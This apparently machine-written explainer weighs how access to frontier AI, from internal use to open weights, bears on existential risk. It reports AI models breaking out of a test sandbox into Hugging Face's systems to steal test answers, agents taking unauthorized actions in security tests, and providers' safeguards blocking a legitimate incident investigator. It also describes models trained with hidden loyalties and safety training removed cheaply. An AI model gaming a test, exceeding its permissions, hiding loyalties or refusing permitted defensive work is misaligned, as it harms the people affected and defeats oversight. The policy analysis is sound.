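# Frontier AI and Existential Risk: Who Should Have Access, and Who May Build It

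## What do "access", "frontier AI" and "existential risk" mean here?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, including models that their makers have not released. Companies, governments and researchers disagree about whether the world is safer if many or few have access to such models. This disagreement led to two public letters, four days apart, in July 2026. In Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a large group of companies urged US policymakers not to restrict open weights, meaning models whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reported on the other letter, "Pacing the Frontier", in which employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing frontier AI development if that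 becomes necessary.

### Existential risk and recoverable disaster

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A disaster can kill many millions of people without meeting this definition. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) gives the 1918 influenza pandemic, which killed 50 to 100 million people, as an example of a catastrophe that humanity could recover from. Humanity recovered so completely that the pandemic barely shows on a graph of world population.

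A government that used AI surveillance and automated weapons to make itself permanently impossible to remove could count as existential even if nobody died in the takeover, because later generations could not reverse it. The same government would not count if it lasted only ten years. Bostrom classed a decade-long Nazi-style empire as an "endurable" risk, while insisting that endurable does not mean acceptable.

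Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, explains why the line is drawn at recovery using the philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison of peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people see the biggest gap between peace and the 99% war. Parfit thought the gap between 99% and 100% was far bigger, since survivors could rebuild and the Earth should stay habitable for another billion years. This argument depends on giving weight to people who do not exist yet. A reader who gives them none will still think extinction terrible, but will have less reason to treat it as a separate category.

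Extinction is also an imperfect test of existential catastrophe. Greaves pointed out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will run down, so only premature extinction can be the catastrophe. And people can lose their future while staying alive. For AI, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) separate three endpoints in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*: extinction, irreversible collapse of civilization, and permanent disempowerment, in which people lose any real say over where civilization goes, possibly while living in comfort.

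Ordinary harm is therefore difficult to use as evidence of existential risk. Shortly before the second letter, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment and into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test. This was a real failure of control, but for it to lead to an existential outcome, the harm would have to spread widely, and attempts to stop it and recover from it would have to fail. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that each of those steps needs its own argument. In this case, Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion before OpenAI had traced it to its own test.

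The absence of past catastrophes proves little either. People learned to manage fires, epidemics and industrial accidents by trial and error, but that doesn't work for a catastrophe that leaves no chance to try again. A low estimate of the risk doesn't settle the matter, because the analysis may be wrong. As a made-up example, suppose an analysis puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a million, one in a thousand such analyses contains a serious mistake, and the true chance is one in a hundred when there is a mistake. The possibility of a mistake then contributes a risk of one in 100,000, ten times the original estimate. Bostrom concluded more generally that most of the risk from very unlikely disasters may come from the chance that the experts are wrong.

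### The ladder of access

"Open" and "closed" are too coarse to describe most of a developer's choices about access. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels, from systems that outsiders may not know exist to systems with every component public. Five levels are enough for questions about catastrophe.

| Rung | Who can use the model | Who can change it | Can the developer withdraw access? | Who can watch its use |
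|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The developer's staff and its own AI agents | The developer | Yes | The developer |
| Vetted access | Approved users, such as security teams or government agencies | The developer, and approved users who hold a copy | Yes on the developer's servers; not reliably after a download | The developer, if it runs the model |
| Public service | Anyone with an account | The developer, and customers within limits it sets | Yes | The developer |
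| Open weights | Anyone with enough hardware | Anyone with hardware and skill | No | Nobody beyond whoever runs each copy |
| Published methods and training code | Anyone who can afford to train a version | Anyone who trains one | No | Nobody beyond whoever runs each version |

Even a model kept for internal use, the most closed level of access, can reach outside systems. One of the two models that got into Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. According to Nolan, the company afterwards deactivated and encrypted it and restricted researchers' access to it. A firm that holds the only copy of a model can easily withdraw it, but outsiders depend on that firm to notice when it should.

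Vetted access can mean that a developer runs the model on its own servers and lets approved people use it, or that it lets them download the model's weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes downloads for credentialed researchers only, modeled on access to medical collections such as the UK Biobank. Solaiman was doubtful about gated downloads because an approved user can pass the weights to a colleague, and the developer has no sure way of knowing. Gating still restricts access, but imperfectly. When Stability AI opened a hosted version of its image model Stable Diffusion in 2022, before releasing the weights, somebody leaked them within 12 days.

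Approved users also differ in how much of a model they can examine. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes three levels of access for outside testers. With black-box access they can only query the model, with white-box access they can examine its internals, and grey-box access falls in between. A model open to many vetted testers may therefore get less scrutiny than one open to a few testers with deeper access.

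With a public service, millions of people can use a model that never leaves the developer's computers. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026), a host can monitor use, limit its rate, cut off a customer, update the safeguards, investigate abuse, and shut the model down. In June 2026, Anthropic shut down its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to comply with US export controls. The Next Web reported that Anthropic could not practically enforce a nationality rule across a shared cloud service, so it switched the models off worldwide and restored them some weeks later.

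When somebody downloads a model's open weights, the developer loses all of those controls over that copy. The companies behind the July letter concede this. Safeguards are also cheap to remove. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for under $200 of computing. A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time, but it cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

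Anyone can download an open-weight model, but Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that running and retraining the largest ones takes substantial computing power and expertise. They therefore expect malicious use of those models to come mainly from well-resourced groups. Open-weight access still matters for frontier AI because, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 came close to the performance of the leading US models in July 2026.

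Most models that people call "open source" come with public weights, but their training data and code stay private. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger et al., 2023) argues that the risks and benefits depend on which components a developer makes public. BigScience, a group of over 1,000 researchers, released all three for its language model BLOOM. A company can also publish a training method but keep the weights private, in which case outsiders have no model to run but rivals learn a good deal about how to make their own.

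### Using a model and building one

Publishing methods helps more people build models, while the other levels of access mostly let more people use them. Suppose three companies have the chips, data and staff to train a certain model, and one of them offers it on a website that a billion people visit. A huge number of people can then use the model, but only three companies can build it. If the company posts the weights, it loses control over how the model is used, and outsiders can adapt it in ways the company never allowed, but there are still only three organisations able to train such a model from scratch.

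The distinction explains how OpenAI could sign the first July letter and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the second, as Willison (2026) reports in *Open letters about AI development*. Someone can consistently want many people to run and modify today's models and also want some means of slowing the construction of future ones.

A model with few users is not necessarily safe either. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in the company's statement on open weights of 27 July 2026 that the most dangerous model may be one that a state trains in secret and gives only to its army and security services. Rules about public access would not affect such a model. Only measures that affect who can build it would help, and Amodei proposes keeping powerful chips from authoritarian governments.

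Being able to use a model can also help a developer build one. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on another model's outputs, which takes far less computing than training from scratch. Amodei believes this can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the US frontier, though not past it. His company, Anthropic, sells access to closed models and so has a commercial reason to dislike the practice. Still, if his estimate is roughly right, offering a model to the public also gives rivals some help in building their own.

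### Four routes to catastrophe

Access could affect existential risk by four main routes:

- Deliberate misuse is the use of AI by people who intend mass harm, and wider access could put the means within reach of more of them.
- Loss of control is AI systems pursuing aims their makers did not intend, in ways people cannot stop; wider access means more places where safeguards can fail, and more people able to find the faults.
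- War or racing between rivals could end in disaster directly or through skipped precautions, and wider access could help those behind catch up and so press the leader to hurry.
- Power concentration is a small group gaining control over others that ordinary checks cannot undo, and wider access could leave the others with comparable tools to resist it.

Evidence on the direction of these effects is limited. The Institute for Security and Technology based *How Does Access Impact Risk?* on working groups, interviews and a survey. It concluded that malicious use and the removal of humans from decisions both become more likely as access widens. It expected a race to the bottom on safety to worsen only at the highest levels of access, assuming the winner takes all. These conclusions are structured expert opinions, not measurements of outcomes, and they do not address power concentration.

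Tse and colleagues found no substantial evidence that open weights increase the risk of loss of control more than closed release does, so they left it out of their framework's list of risks. Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open models, co-wrote the framework. A lack of evidence about something so new is also weak support for concluding that open weights add no risk.

### Adding up opposed effects

A policy can increase the risk from one route and reduce it from another, so its effect on total risk depends on the sum of these changes. The table uses invented numbers to compare two policies for the same model over the same period.

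| Route (invented numbers) | Chance of existential catastrophe with vetted access | Chance with open weights | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate misuse | 1.0% | 2.0% | +1.0 |
| Loss of control | 3.0% | 3.2% | +0.2 |
| War or racing | 1.5% | 1.8% | +0.3 |
| Power concentration | 2.5% | 1.3% | −1.2 |

The increases come to 1.5 points and the decrease to 1.2, so open weights raise the total by 0.3 points, from 8.0% to 8.3%. If open weights cut the risk from power concentration to 0.7% instead of 1.3%, the decrease would be 1.8 points and the total would fall to 7.7%. Two people could therefore agree on every other figure, including that open weights double the risk of misuse, and still disagree about whether open weights raise or lower the total. Showing that access makes misuse more likely, or that it spreads power, is not enough to show whether it makes extinction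 or permanent ruin more or less likely.

Adding the probabilities assumes that only one of the four catastrophes can happen. If they were independent, the total would be 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄), where each p is the probability in one row of the table. That gives 7.8% with vetted access and 8.1% with open weights, so the conclusion doesn't change.

Dependence between the routes is harder to handle. A developer racing a rival may cut its safety tests short, which would raise the chance of losing control, and a government that fears losing a war may seize powers it never gives back. So a policy that changes one row will often change others. Anyone filling in real numbers also has to choose one row for a race that ends in loss of control, because entering it in both would count the same catastrophe twice.

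## How could wider access to frontier AI raise existential risk?

The simplest argument against wide access is that the more people can cause a catastrophe, the more likely it is that one of them will. Suppose that n people or groups can each use an AI system to cause a catastrophe, that each has the same probability p of doing so in a given year, and that they act independently. The probability that a given one of them doesn't cause a catastrophe that year is 1 − p. The probability that none of them does is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the probability that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The table shows this probability for p = one in a million.

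| Number of actors | Expected attacks in a year | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 10,000,000 | 10 | over 99.99% |

A million actors would produce an average of one attack a year, but the chance of at least one attack in a given year is 63%, because some years would have two or three and others none. The people in the bottom row are no more dangerous than those in the top row, but there are more of them. Pointing out that nearly all users are harmless therefore doesn't answer the argument.

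### Lethal technology in many hands

In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017), John Sotos, a physician with the California National Guard, uses this reasoning to ask why astronomers see no sign of other civilizations. He imagines a civilization in which E actors each control some means of ending it, and each has a yearly chance P of using it. The civilization survives y years with probability (1 − P) raised to the power E × y. The median survival time, when this probability falls to one half, is about 0.7/(E × P) years. With 10,000 actors and a yearly chance of one in ten million each, the median is 700 years, and the chance that the civilization ends within ten years is 1%.

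Sotos put today's E at about two, meaning the leaders of the United States and Russia with their nuclear arsenals. Biotechnology could raise it quickly. To estimate roughly how many people might have the skill, Sotos counted the names on scientific papers about genetic techniques from 2008 to 2015. There were about 1.5 million, of which roughly 180,000 appeared on five or more papers. Sotos admits that far fewer people than that engineer organisms. A civilization "ends" in this model when it can no longer send signals into space, which is a looser standard than existential catastrophe.

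Bostrom raises a similar worry without equations in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which considers what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and some glass. In any large population, a few people would destroy a city out of hatred, delusion or curiosity. Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world gets much better at policing individuals and at coordinating between states. Bostrom leaves open whether it is true, but thinks nobody should be confident that it is false. Devastation here means that at least 15% of the world's people die, or that world output falls by more than half for over a decade.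 Humanity could recover from either, so the hypothesis could be true without an existential catastrophe following.

Bostrom qualifies the argument from numbers by estimating that halving the apocalyptic residual might cut this kind of risk by only 5% or 10%. The table shows why. If a technology would lead to ten expected attacks a year, halving the number of attackers leaves five, and the chance of at least one is still above 99%. If it would lead to 0.001 expected attacks, halving the attackers halves the risk. Restricting access therefore does the most good while attacks are still unlikely and can be nearly useless once they are close to certain.

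Bostrom regards restriction as a stopgap, because other people will rediscover what one group keeps secret. It could still help in the first years of a dangerous technology, when using it takes special equipment that few people have. The paper's lasting remedy is surveillance thorough enough to catch anyone preparing mass destruction, together with much stronger global governance. Bostrom says almost nothing there about the drawbacks, which are large because these measures would increase the risk from power concentration while reducing the risk from misuse.

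### Where the arithmetic can go wrong

The formula assumes that the actors are independent, but people who use the same AI model are not. Suppose researchers think a model is equally likely to be useless for some attack, making p zero for everyone, or to work, making p two in a million for everyone. The average p is still one in a million, and a million actors still produce one expected attack. But the chance of at least one attack falls from 63% to 43%, because there is a 50% chance that none of them can carry it out. Uncertainty that affects all actors alike therefore lengthens a civilization's life, contrary to Sotos's claim that any spread in P around its average shortens it. The claim does hold when the spread comes from some individuals being more dangerous than others.

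The risk can also rise if one attack prompts others. Bostrom expects that after a first attack, the method would be on everybody's mind and more people would try it. This matters when civilization survives the first attack.

Deciding whom to count is a more serious problem. Sotos includes only actors who can make or obtain the weapon and also deliver it, which is why E stayed at two although the designs for nuclear weapons are comparatively well known. A person who gains access to a frontier model should therefore be counted only if the model was the one thing they lacked. If a million people get the model but only one in a hundred has the materials, the equipment and the patience, then n is 10,000 and the yearly chance in the example above falls from 63% to about 1%.

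AI might, however, supply more of those ingredients than earlier tools did. AI Impacts' *Arguments for AI x-risk from catastrophic tools* (2024) points out that large projects have always needed many people's labor, which has held back projects that most people would refuse to join or would report to the police. An AI system that does the work of a team removes the need to recruit one. AI Impacts adds that the argument identifies an effect but doesn't establish how strong it is. How much of what attackers lack AI can supply has to be measured separately for each kind of attack, and biological weapons are the hardest case because so much depends on laboratory work.

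### Can defense keep up?

The expected number of attacks is n × p, where n is the number of people with access and p is the average probability that one of them attacks. Wider access lowers this number only if p falls by a larger factor than n rises. New users are probably less dangerous on average than the first ones, so p falls as access widens, but that alone can't reduce the total because the dangerous users still have access.

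If a thousand approved users each have a one-in-a-million chance of carrying out a successful attack in a given year, the expected number of attacks is 0.001 a year. Admitting 999,000 more people who are each ten times less dangerous would cut the average risk per user almost tenfold, but it would raise expected attacks about a hundredfold, to 0.1 a year. To offset that increase, wider access would have to help defenders stop about 99 of every 100 attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

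Wider access to frontier AI could raise existential risk if it fails to produce a stable balance of power. Meta's chief executive, Zuckerberg, calls such a balance "the foundation of safety" in *The Future is for Everyone* (2026). David Wroe of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute objects, in Open Forum's *Balance of terror* (2026), that strategists spent whole careers working out how to keep a nuclear balance stable between what were largely two players, and that nobody knows how to do it with 8.3 billion. Wroe adds that the world might have to live through a period of serious attacks before it reached any balance. The number of people doesn't settle much by itself, since most of them would be on the defenders' side. The risk depends on whether a defender with the same model can undo what an attacker does with it.

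History offers only weak reassurance. Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, argues that new technologies seldom tip the balance between attack and defense for long. He relies partly on death rates in conflict, which have no obvious long-run trend. A reply, *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, objects that deaths in conflict do not measure the balance. This seems right, because attack could become far easier while deaths stayed flat, for instance if states deterred one another. Deterrence also does not work on the apocalyptic residual, the few actors who would destroy civilization whatever the consequences for themselves.

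*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) models what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. Suppose a piece of software has 100 hidden flaws. An attacker and a defender each search at random, and a flaw is useful to the attacker only if the defender has missed it. If the attacker finds A flaws and the defender finds D, the attacker can expect A × (100 − D)/100 usable ones.

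| Flaws found by each side | Usable flaws the attacker can expect |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

If attackers and defenders increase their search for flaws equally, the attackers benefit at first and the defenders benefit later. When both sides search little, they rarely find the same flaws, so more searching mostly gives attackers new openings. As the search grows, defenders eventually find nearly all the flaws, and few openings remain. Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a model of land invasion, where a small defending army leaves gaps in its line but a large enough one covers the whole front.

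Giving everybody a better AI model raises the effort of attackers and defenders at once, so the same release could be harmful at one level of capability and helpful at a higher one. Garfinkel and Dafoe also calculated that the defender gains when the two sides tend to find the same flaws, which they might well do if both are running the same AI. But they assumed that no new flaws appear during the search, and that a flaw is harmless once the defender finds it, whereas real defenders still have to write a patch and get people to install it.

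The later, defensive phase comes only where a defender can cover every point of attack. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a defender can do this against missiles. If each interceptor stops its missile 90% of the time, then on average one of ten missiles gets past ten interceptors, and ten of a hundred get past a hundred. Growth on both sides therefore keeps favoring the attacker. Garfinkel and Dafoe left pathogens for future work. That gap matters because the case for restricting access would be much stronger if pathogens follow the same pattern as missiles than if they follow the pattern of software.

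### One optimist is enough

Apart from the danger posed by a model's users, the decision to release it can go wrong even when everyone deciding means well. Several developers may have models of similar strength, and if one judges release beneficial, it can publish its model's weights even though most of the others judge release too dangerous. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, called this the unilateralist's curse. It resembles the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be someone who has overestimated the prize's value.

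Suppose that the true value of releasing a model is −1, so that release does net harm. Each developer's estimate equals the true value plus a random error, normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 1. A developer wrongly favors release when its error is greater than +1, which happens about 16% of the time. If five developers judge independently, the chance that at least one wrongly favors release is 1 − 0.84⁵, or about 58%. This example assumes that no developer is selfish or biased. Real developers also have commercial motives, which would add to the risk.

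The size of the effect depends on how independent the errors are. If all five developers rely on the same safety tests and misread them in the same way, they amount to one judge, and the figure goes back to 16%. Real developers' errors are probably partly correlated, which would put the figure somewhere in between.

Bostrom and colleagues propose three kinds of remedy. The first is for the judges to share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. But people often still disagree afterwards, and when the research is dangerous, sharing it may itself cause the harm. The second is for each judge to correct for the curse alone, by estimating the release's value as if everyone else thought it a bad idea. In their example, where good and bad initiatives are equally common, each of two judges should act only if their estimate is above 0.54, and each of four only if it is above 1. For the harmful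 release described here, a threshold of 1 would cut the chance that at least one of four judges acts from about 50% to about 9%.

The third remedy is to defer to the group when acting, while still thinking for oneself. A majority vote among the five developers would approve the harmful release only about 3% of the time. Even letting one arbitrarily chosen developer decide for all five would lower the error rate to 16%. American microbiologists set a precedent for deferring to the group in 1974, when they agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety together. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar, California, produced guidelines the following year.

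Applying any of this to AI requires deciding who gets a vote. Bostrom and colleagues note that a vote among those able to act leaves out anyone who thought the project too dangerous and so never acquired the ability. A poll of frontier developers would be biased in the same way, and it would also leave out the billions of people whom the release affects. National law doesn't solve the problem either, because countries would then disagree instead of companies, and the most permissive country would decide.

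Letting any one judge block a release creates the opposite error. If the true value of a release is +1 and each of five judges has a veto, the chance that at least one wrongly blocks it is again 58%. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the United Nations Security Council, where any of five permanent members can veto a resolution. The curse therefore doesn't justify giving every worried party a veto. A majority vote does well in both cases, and wrongly blocks the good release only 3% of the time.

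The forum essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that many people in history were right to act alone, such as Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery, and the doctor Ignaz Semmelweis. A general rule of conformity would have stopped some of them. Bostrom and colleagues accept that universal conformity might not have done good overall, and suggest that past societies may have suppressed independent action so heavily that the curse helped correct for it. The essay's examples are a good reason not to apply that rule everywhere, but they are less persuasive about releasing a model's weights, because a mistaken release, unlike a mistaken medical theory, can't be taken back.

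### Copies that nobody can recall

Open weights are a special case because the developer cannot recall, monitor or safeguard the copies, and so cannot correct a mistaken release. If somebody discovers two years later that the model can do something dangerous, the developer can warn people and publish a safer version, but the old copies will still work.

In Sotos's formula, the length of exposure matters as much as the number of users. Suppose a million people use a model that unexpectedly makes some catastrophic attack possible, with a chance of one in a hundred million per user per year. If the developer hosts the model, notices the danger after a month and shuts the service down, the total chance of catastrophe is about 0.08%. If the weights are public and the danger lasts ten years, it is about 9.5%. These numbers are invented, and the second assumes that nobody develops a defense in the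 meantime. Still, most of the gap comes from the longer exposure, which the developer can limit only while it controls the model.

Testing a model before release gives less protection than it seems to, because users then change the weights that were tested. Toh and Jain describe how people retrain a published model, merge it with others, compress it to run on cheaper hardware, connect it to tools and upload the result for others to modify. Nobody has to test these modified versions. Retraining can weaken safeguards unintentionally, and in one experiment they cite, retraining on harmless data did so. Researchers have also removed a closed model's safeguards through its provider's retraining service, but there the provider can detect the attempt and cut the customer off.

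Unlike closed access, an open release cannot be undone, so a developer that is unsure whether a model is safe to release openly has a reason to wait. That reason is weaker when a comparable model is already public, because waiting then prevents little harm. Closed weights also cannot be recovered once someone steals them.

### Careless operators

The argument from numbers also applies to loss of control, but here the relevant group includes everyone who runs an autonomous system, not just those who want to do harm. In this case, p is the chance that one of them runs it so carelessly that it pursues an unintended aim and nobody can stop it. For example, a well-meaning user might give an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks on its own) access to money and passwords, turn off the approval prompts because they are annoying, and leave it running over a weekend. Checking users' intentions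 would not catch this person, because they mean no harm.

The number of such operators is growing. Sunnetci (2026), in *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg warns against concentration of power*, reports that Meta's open-weight model Muse Glimmer can run agents on a home computer with a single consumer graphics chip and no internet connection. But Muse Glimmer is small by frontier standards, and an operator adds to existential risk only if their system is capable enough to resist attempts to stop it. The number of people running such systems depends on how soon open models become that capable.

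AI agents already overstep their instructions, even when experts run them. The Indian Express' *Personal AI for everyone, billions for data centres* (2026) describes incidents in which agents built on models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot took unauthorized actions during cybersecurity tests meant to measure what the agents could do. This will presumably happen more often when less experienced people run agents without a test plan. But the incidents are also evidence that limiting AI to a few groups does not reduce p to zero, and competition between developers may raise it.

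It is again doubtful that failures would be independent. If a fault comes from how an operator set up a system, a million operators give it roughly a million separate chances to occur. But if the fault is in the weights, every copy has it, and it may be about as likely to show up among a thousand copies as among a million. The number of copies then mainly affects how hard they are to stop. A company that hosts them all can shut them down together, whereas with open weights someone has to find each operator and persuade or force them to switch off their own.

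## How could wider access to frontier AI lower existential risk?

The oldest argument for wide access is that if everybody has powerful AI, no single group can use it to dominate the rest. Elon Musk and Sam Altman made this argument in December 2015, when they announced OpenAI as a non-profit research company. In an interview quoted in Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), the journalist Steven Levy asked whether a "Dr. Evil" could also use OpenAI's work. Altman replied that most people are good and together contain the bad ones, and that many AIs would stop the occasional bad actor in the same way. He added that if one AI were vastly stronger than everything else, nothing could counteract it if it went wrong or Dr. Evil got hold of it.

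The launch-day announcement, reproduced in *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), was more guarded, calling for AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". The version of OpenAI's founding statement (2015) now on the company's website doesn't include the word "safely".

In private, Altman had started from the question of who builds AI. He wrote in a May 2015 email to Musk, collected in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, that humanity almost definitely couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. This is a reason to have a second builder, but it doesn't show that the second builder should give its work to everyone.

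### "Dr. Good" and "Dr. Amoral"

Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, replied within a week. He thought the founders were worrying about who would use superintelligence before anyone knew how to make it usable. He replaced Dr. Evil with a race between Dr. Good, who tests an AI until it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who only wants to finish first. Because testing takes years, Dr. Good can win only by having better researchers and better ideas, and would lose that advantage by publishing the ideas.

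The reply depends on two conditions. One is a "hard takeoff", in which AI goes from roughly animal intelligence to far beyond human intelligence in weeks, so there is never a time when many people have AIs of similar strength. The other is that AI is hard to control, so a hasty builder ends up with a dangerous one. Alexander accepted that openness makes most sense if progress is slow and control is easy.

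Several companies have had models of similar strength for years, as Altman hoped, but control has still been difficult, as Alexander feared. Under these conditions, rivals can check any one developer, but each company may also lose control of its own systems.

Alexander was less convincing about power, arguing that a government would break up any company that grew too strong, and that even a world run by Google would be far less bad than extinction. But the government could be the group that seizes power, and a permanent tyranny would be an existential catastrophe, even if a less terrible one than extinction.

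OpenAI's founders soon conceded part of the case. On 2 January 2016, Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google's AI lab DeepMind, sent Alexander's post to Musk and asked for counter-arguments. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI founder, wrote that it would make sense to "start being less open" as AI got closer, and that the "open" in the name meant everyone should share the benefits, to which Musk replied "Yup". Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) reproduces the exchange from court records.

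OpenAI (2024) quoted these emails during its legal dispute with Musk to show he had understood that the mission did not require open-sourcing advanced AI. The quoted passage stops just before Sutskever's remark that sharing everything was still the right strategy for the time being, "for recruitment purposes". From the start, therefore, openness was partly a way to hire people.

### Effects that cut each way

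*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2017) was the first careful academic treatment of the question. Bostrom uses "openness" mostly to mean publishing source code, algorithms and scientific ideas as soon as possible, which helps people build AI as well as use it. He asks how this would affect two problems: getting AI systems to do what their designers intend, and getting the people who control them to use them for the common good.

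| Effect of openness | Existential risk | Bostrom's reason |
|---|---|---|
| A closer race | Up | The leader cannot pause, or accept a slower but safer system, without losing its lead |
| Less chance that a small group captures the future | Down | More people's preferences shape what happens |
| Less chance of one body that can settle global disputes | Probably up | If some technology favors attack, nobody can keep it from spreading |
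| Many AI systems of similar strength | Unclear | They might restrain one another, or they might share a flaw |
| More outside researchers | Down | Insiders deceive themselves more easily about safety than about capability |
| More foresight | Probably down | Governments and the public can prepare |
| A lasting commitment to share | Down | Developers who will benefit from a rival's success have less reason to hurry |

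The first row mattered most to Bostrom. Suppose that making a finished system safe takes six months. A developer with an eight-month lead can do this safety work and still be two months ahead. If publishing its methods has cut its lead to three months, it will finish three months behind a rival that skips the safety work.

Bostrom was also skeptical that many AIs would keep each other in check. He noted that having many competing humans did not improve the long-term prospects of the other human-like species that once shared the planet. Openness could also lead developers to build nearly identical systems from the same code, and these might all fail in the same way.

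Bostrom tentatively concluded that openness about code and science looks bad for existential risk because it makes the race to build AI closer, while openness about safety methods, goals and plans looks good. His conclusion applies only partly to open weights, which give rivals less help in building AI than published methods do and so should tighten the race less.

The paper also argues that Sutskever's plan to open early and close later would add little risk but do little to prevent the monopoly that OpenAI's founders feared. Information shared early would have spread anyway by the time it became dangerous, and a developer that can close whenever it likes has not committed itself to sharing advanced AI.

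### Checks on power

In 2025, the researchers Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explained in detail how a small group could use AI to seize control of a country. They described three factors, any of which could help a coup on its own.

Rulers have always needed other people. A coup needs soldiers who will follow orders, officials who will keep working and a population that will keep the economy running, and coups have failed because too many of these people refused. If AI systems can do these jobs, a leader can replace the people who refuse. This is most dangerous if the systems obey whoever heads the institution, even when the orders are illegal.

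Hidden loyalties would let somebody without formal authority do the same. A person who controls a model's training could make it secretly serve them while it behaves normally in tests. An army or a ministry might then adopt the model without knowing about the loyalty. If the model also helps to build later models, it could pass the loyalty on to those models.

The third part is exclusive access. The few people running a leading AI project might be the only ones able to use systems that surpass human experts at planning, persuasion, hacking and weapons design. They could run huge numbers of copies at once. If those systems also speed up AI research, the project's advantage could grow before outsiders know about it.

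Public use of a model would do little about the first danger, because it would not make an army need its soldiers again. Citizens and journalists could use AI to expose a plot or organize resistance, but a public service runs on its developer's servers, so plotters who control the developer or the government could switch it off. Anthropic withdrew two models worldwide in June 2026 to comply with US export rules, which shows how quickly public access can end.

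Open weights are a better safeguard against a coup because nobody can withdraw them once they are released. But people resisting the coup would still need hardware, which a government can seize or cut off from electricity. Their model might also be much weaker than the one the plotters kept.

Wide use might also expose a hidden loyalty by accident, but a competent plotter would make sure that it appeared only in rare circumstances. Independent auditors with access to the training records and the model's internals would be more likely to find it.

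Rival builders are the more direct answer to exclusive access, because only they have systems of similar strength. A legislature or court is also harder to outmaneuver if it can use the same systems as the executive, and a law can require military AI to refuse illegal orders. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend giving access to several independent bodies, setting rules on use, and auditing systems for hidden loyalties. This is much narrower than releasing open weights to everyone, which would also give the same tools to would-be plotters in countries with weaker institutions.

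So the argument from power supports having several builders and strong institutions more than it supports public access. Open weights add some protection if both fail. That protection could matter a lot, since a failure to check power may be permanent, but its value depends on how far open models are behind the best private ones.

Preventing coups may also reduce the risk of humans losing control of AI, because plotters who replace human staff with AI remove the people who might have noticed it pursuing its own aims.

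### Better defense

Microsoft and the other signatories of a July 2026 letter supporting open weights argued that attackers will use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable strength. They also argued that open models let many teams find and fix weaknesses. The intrusion at Hugging Face by OpenAI's test models, from 9 to 13 July, was a good example for their case.

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company's staff first tried to analyze a log of more than 17,000 actions with frontier models from commercial providers. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator submitting attack code from an attacker. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model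 from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on its own machines, so none of the stolen credentials in the log had to leave the company. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

The models behind the intrusion had fewer restrictions than the ones the defenders tried first. OpenAI (2026) had made them less likely to refuse hacking tasks so that it could measure the most they could do. One of them was a research prototype, and withholding it from the public didn't protect Hugging Face from it. The safeguards on public models also hindered the defenders' response.

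This is evidence that an open model can help defenders in an emergency, but it doesn't show that only open weights could have helped. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to its vetted-access program, which, according to The Record, lets Hugging Face use frontier models without the restrictive filters. If Hugging Face had been in the program before the attack, it might not have needed GLM-5.2 to analyze it. But vetted access requires someone to approve each defender before an attack, and the defender has to send sensitive data to an outside company.

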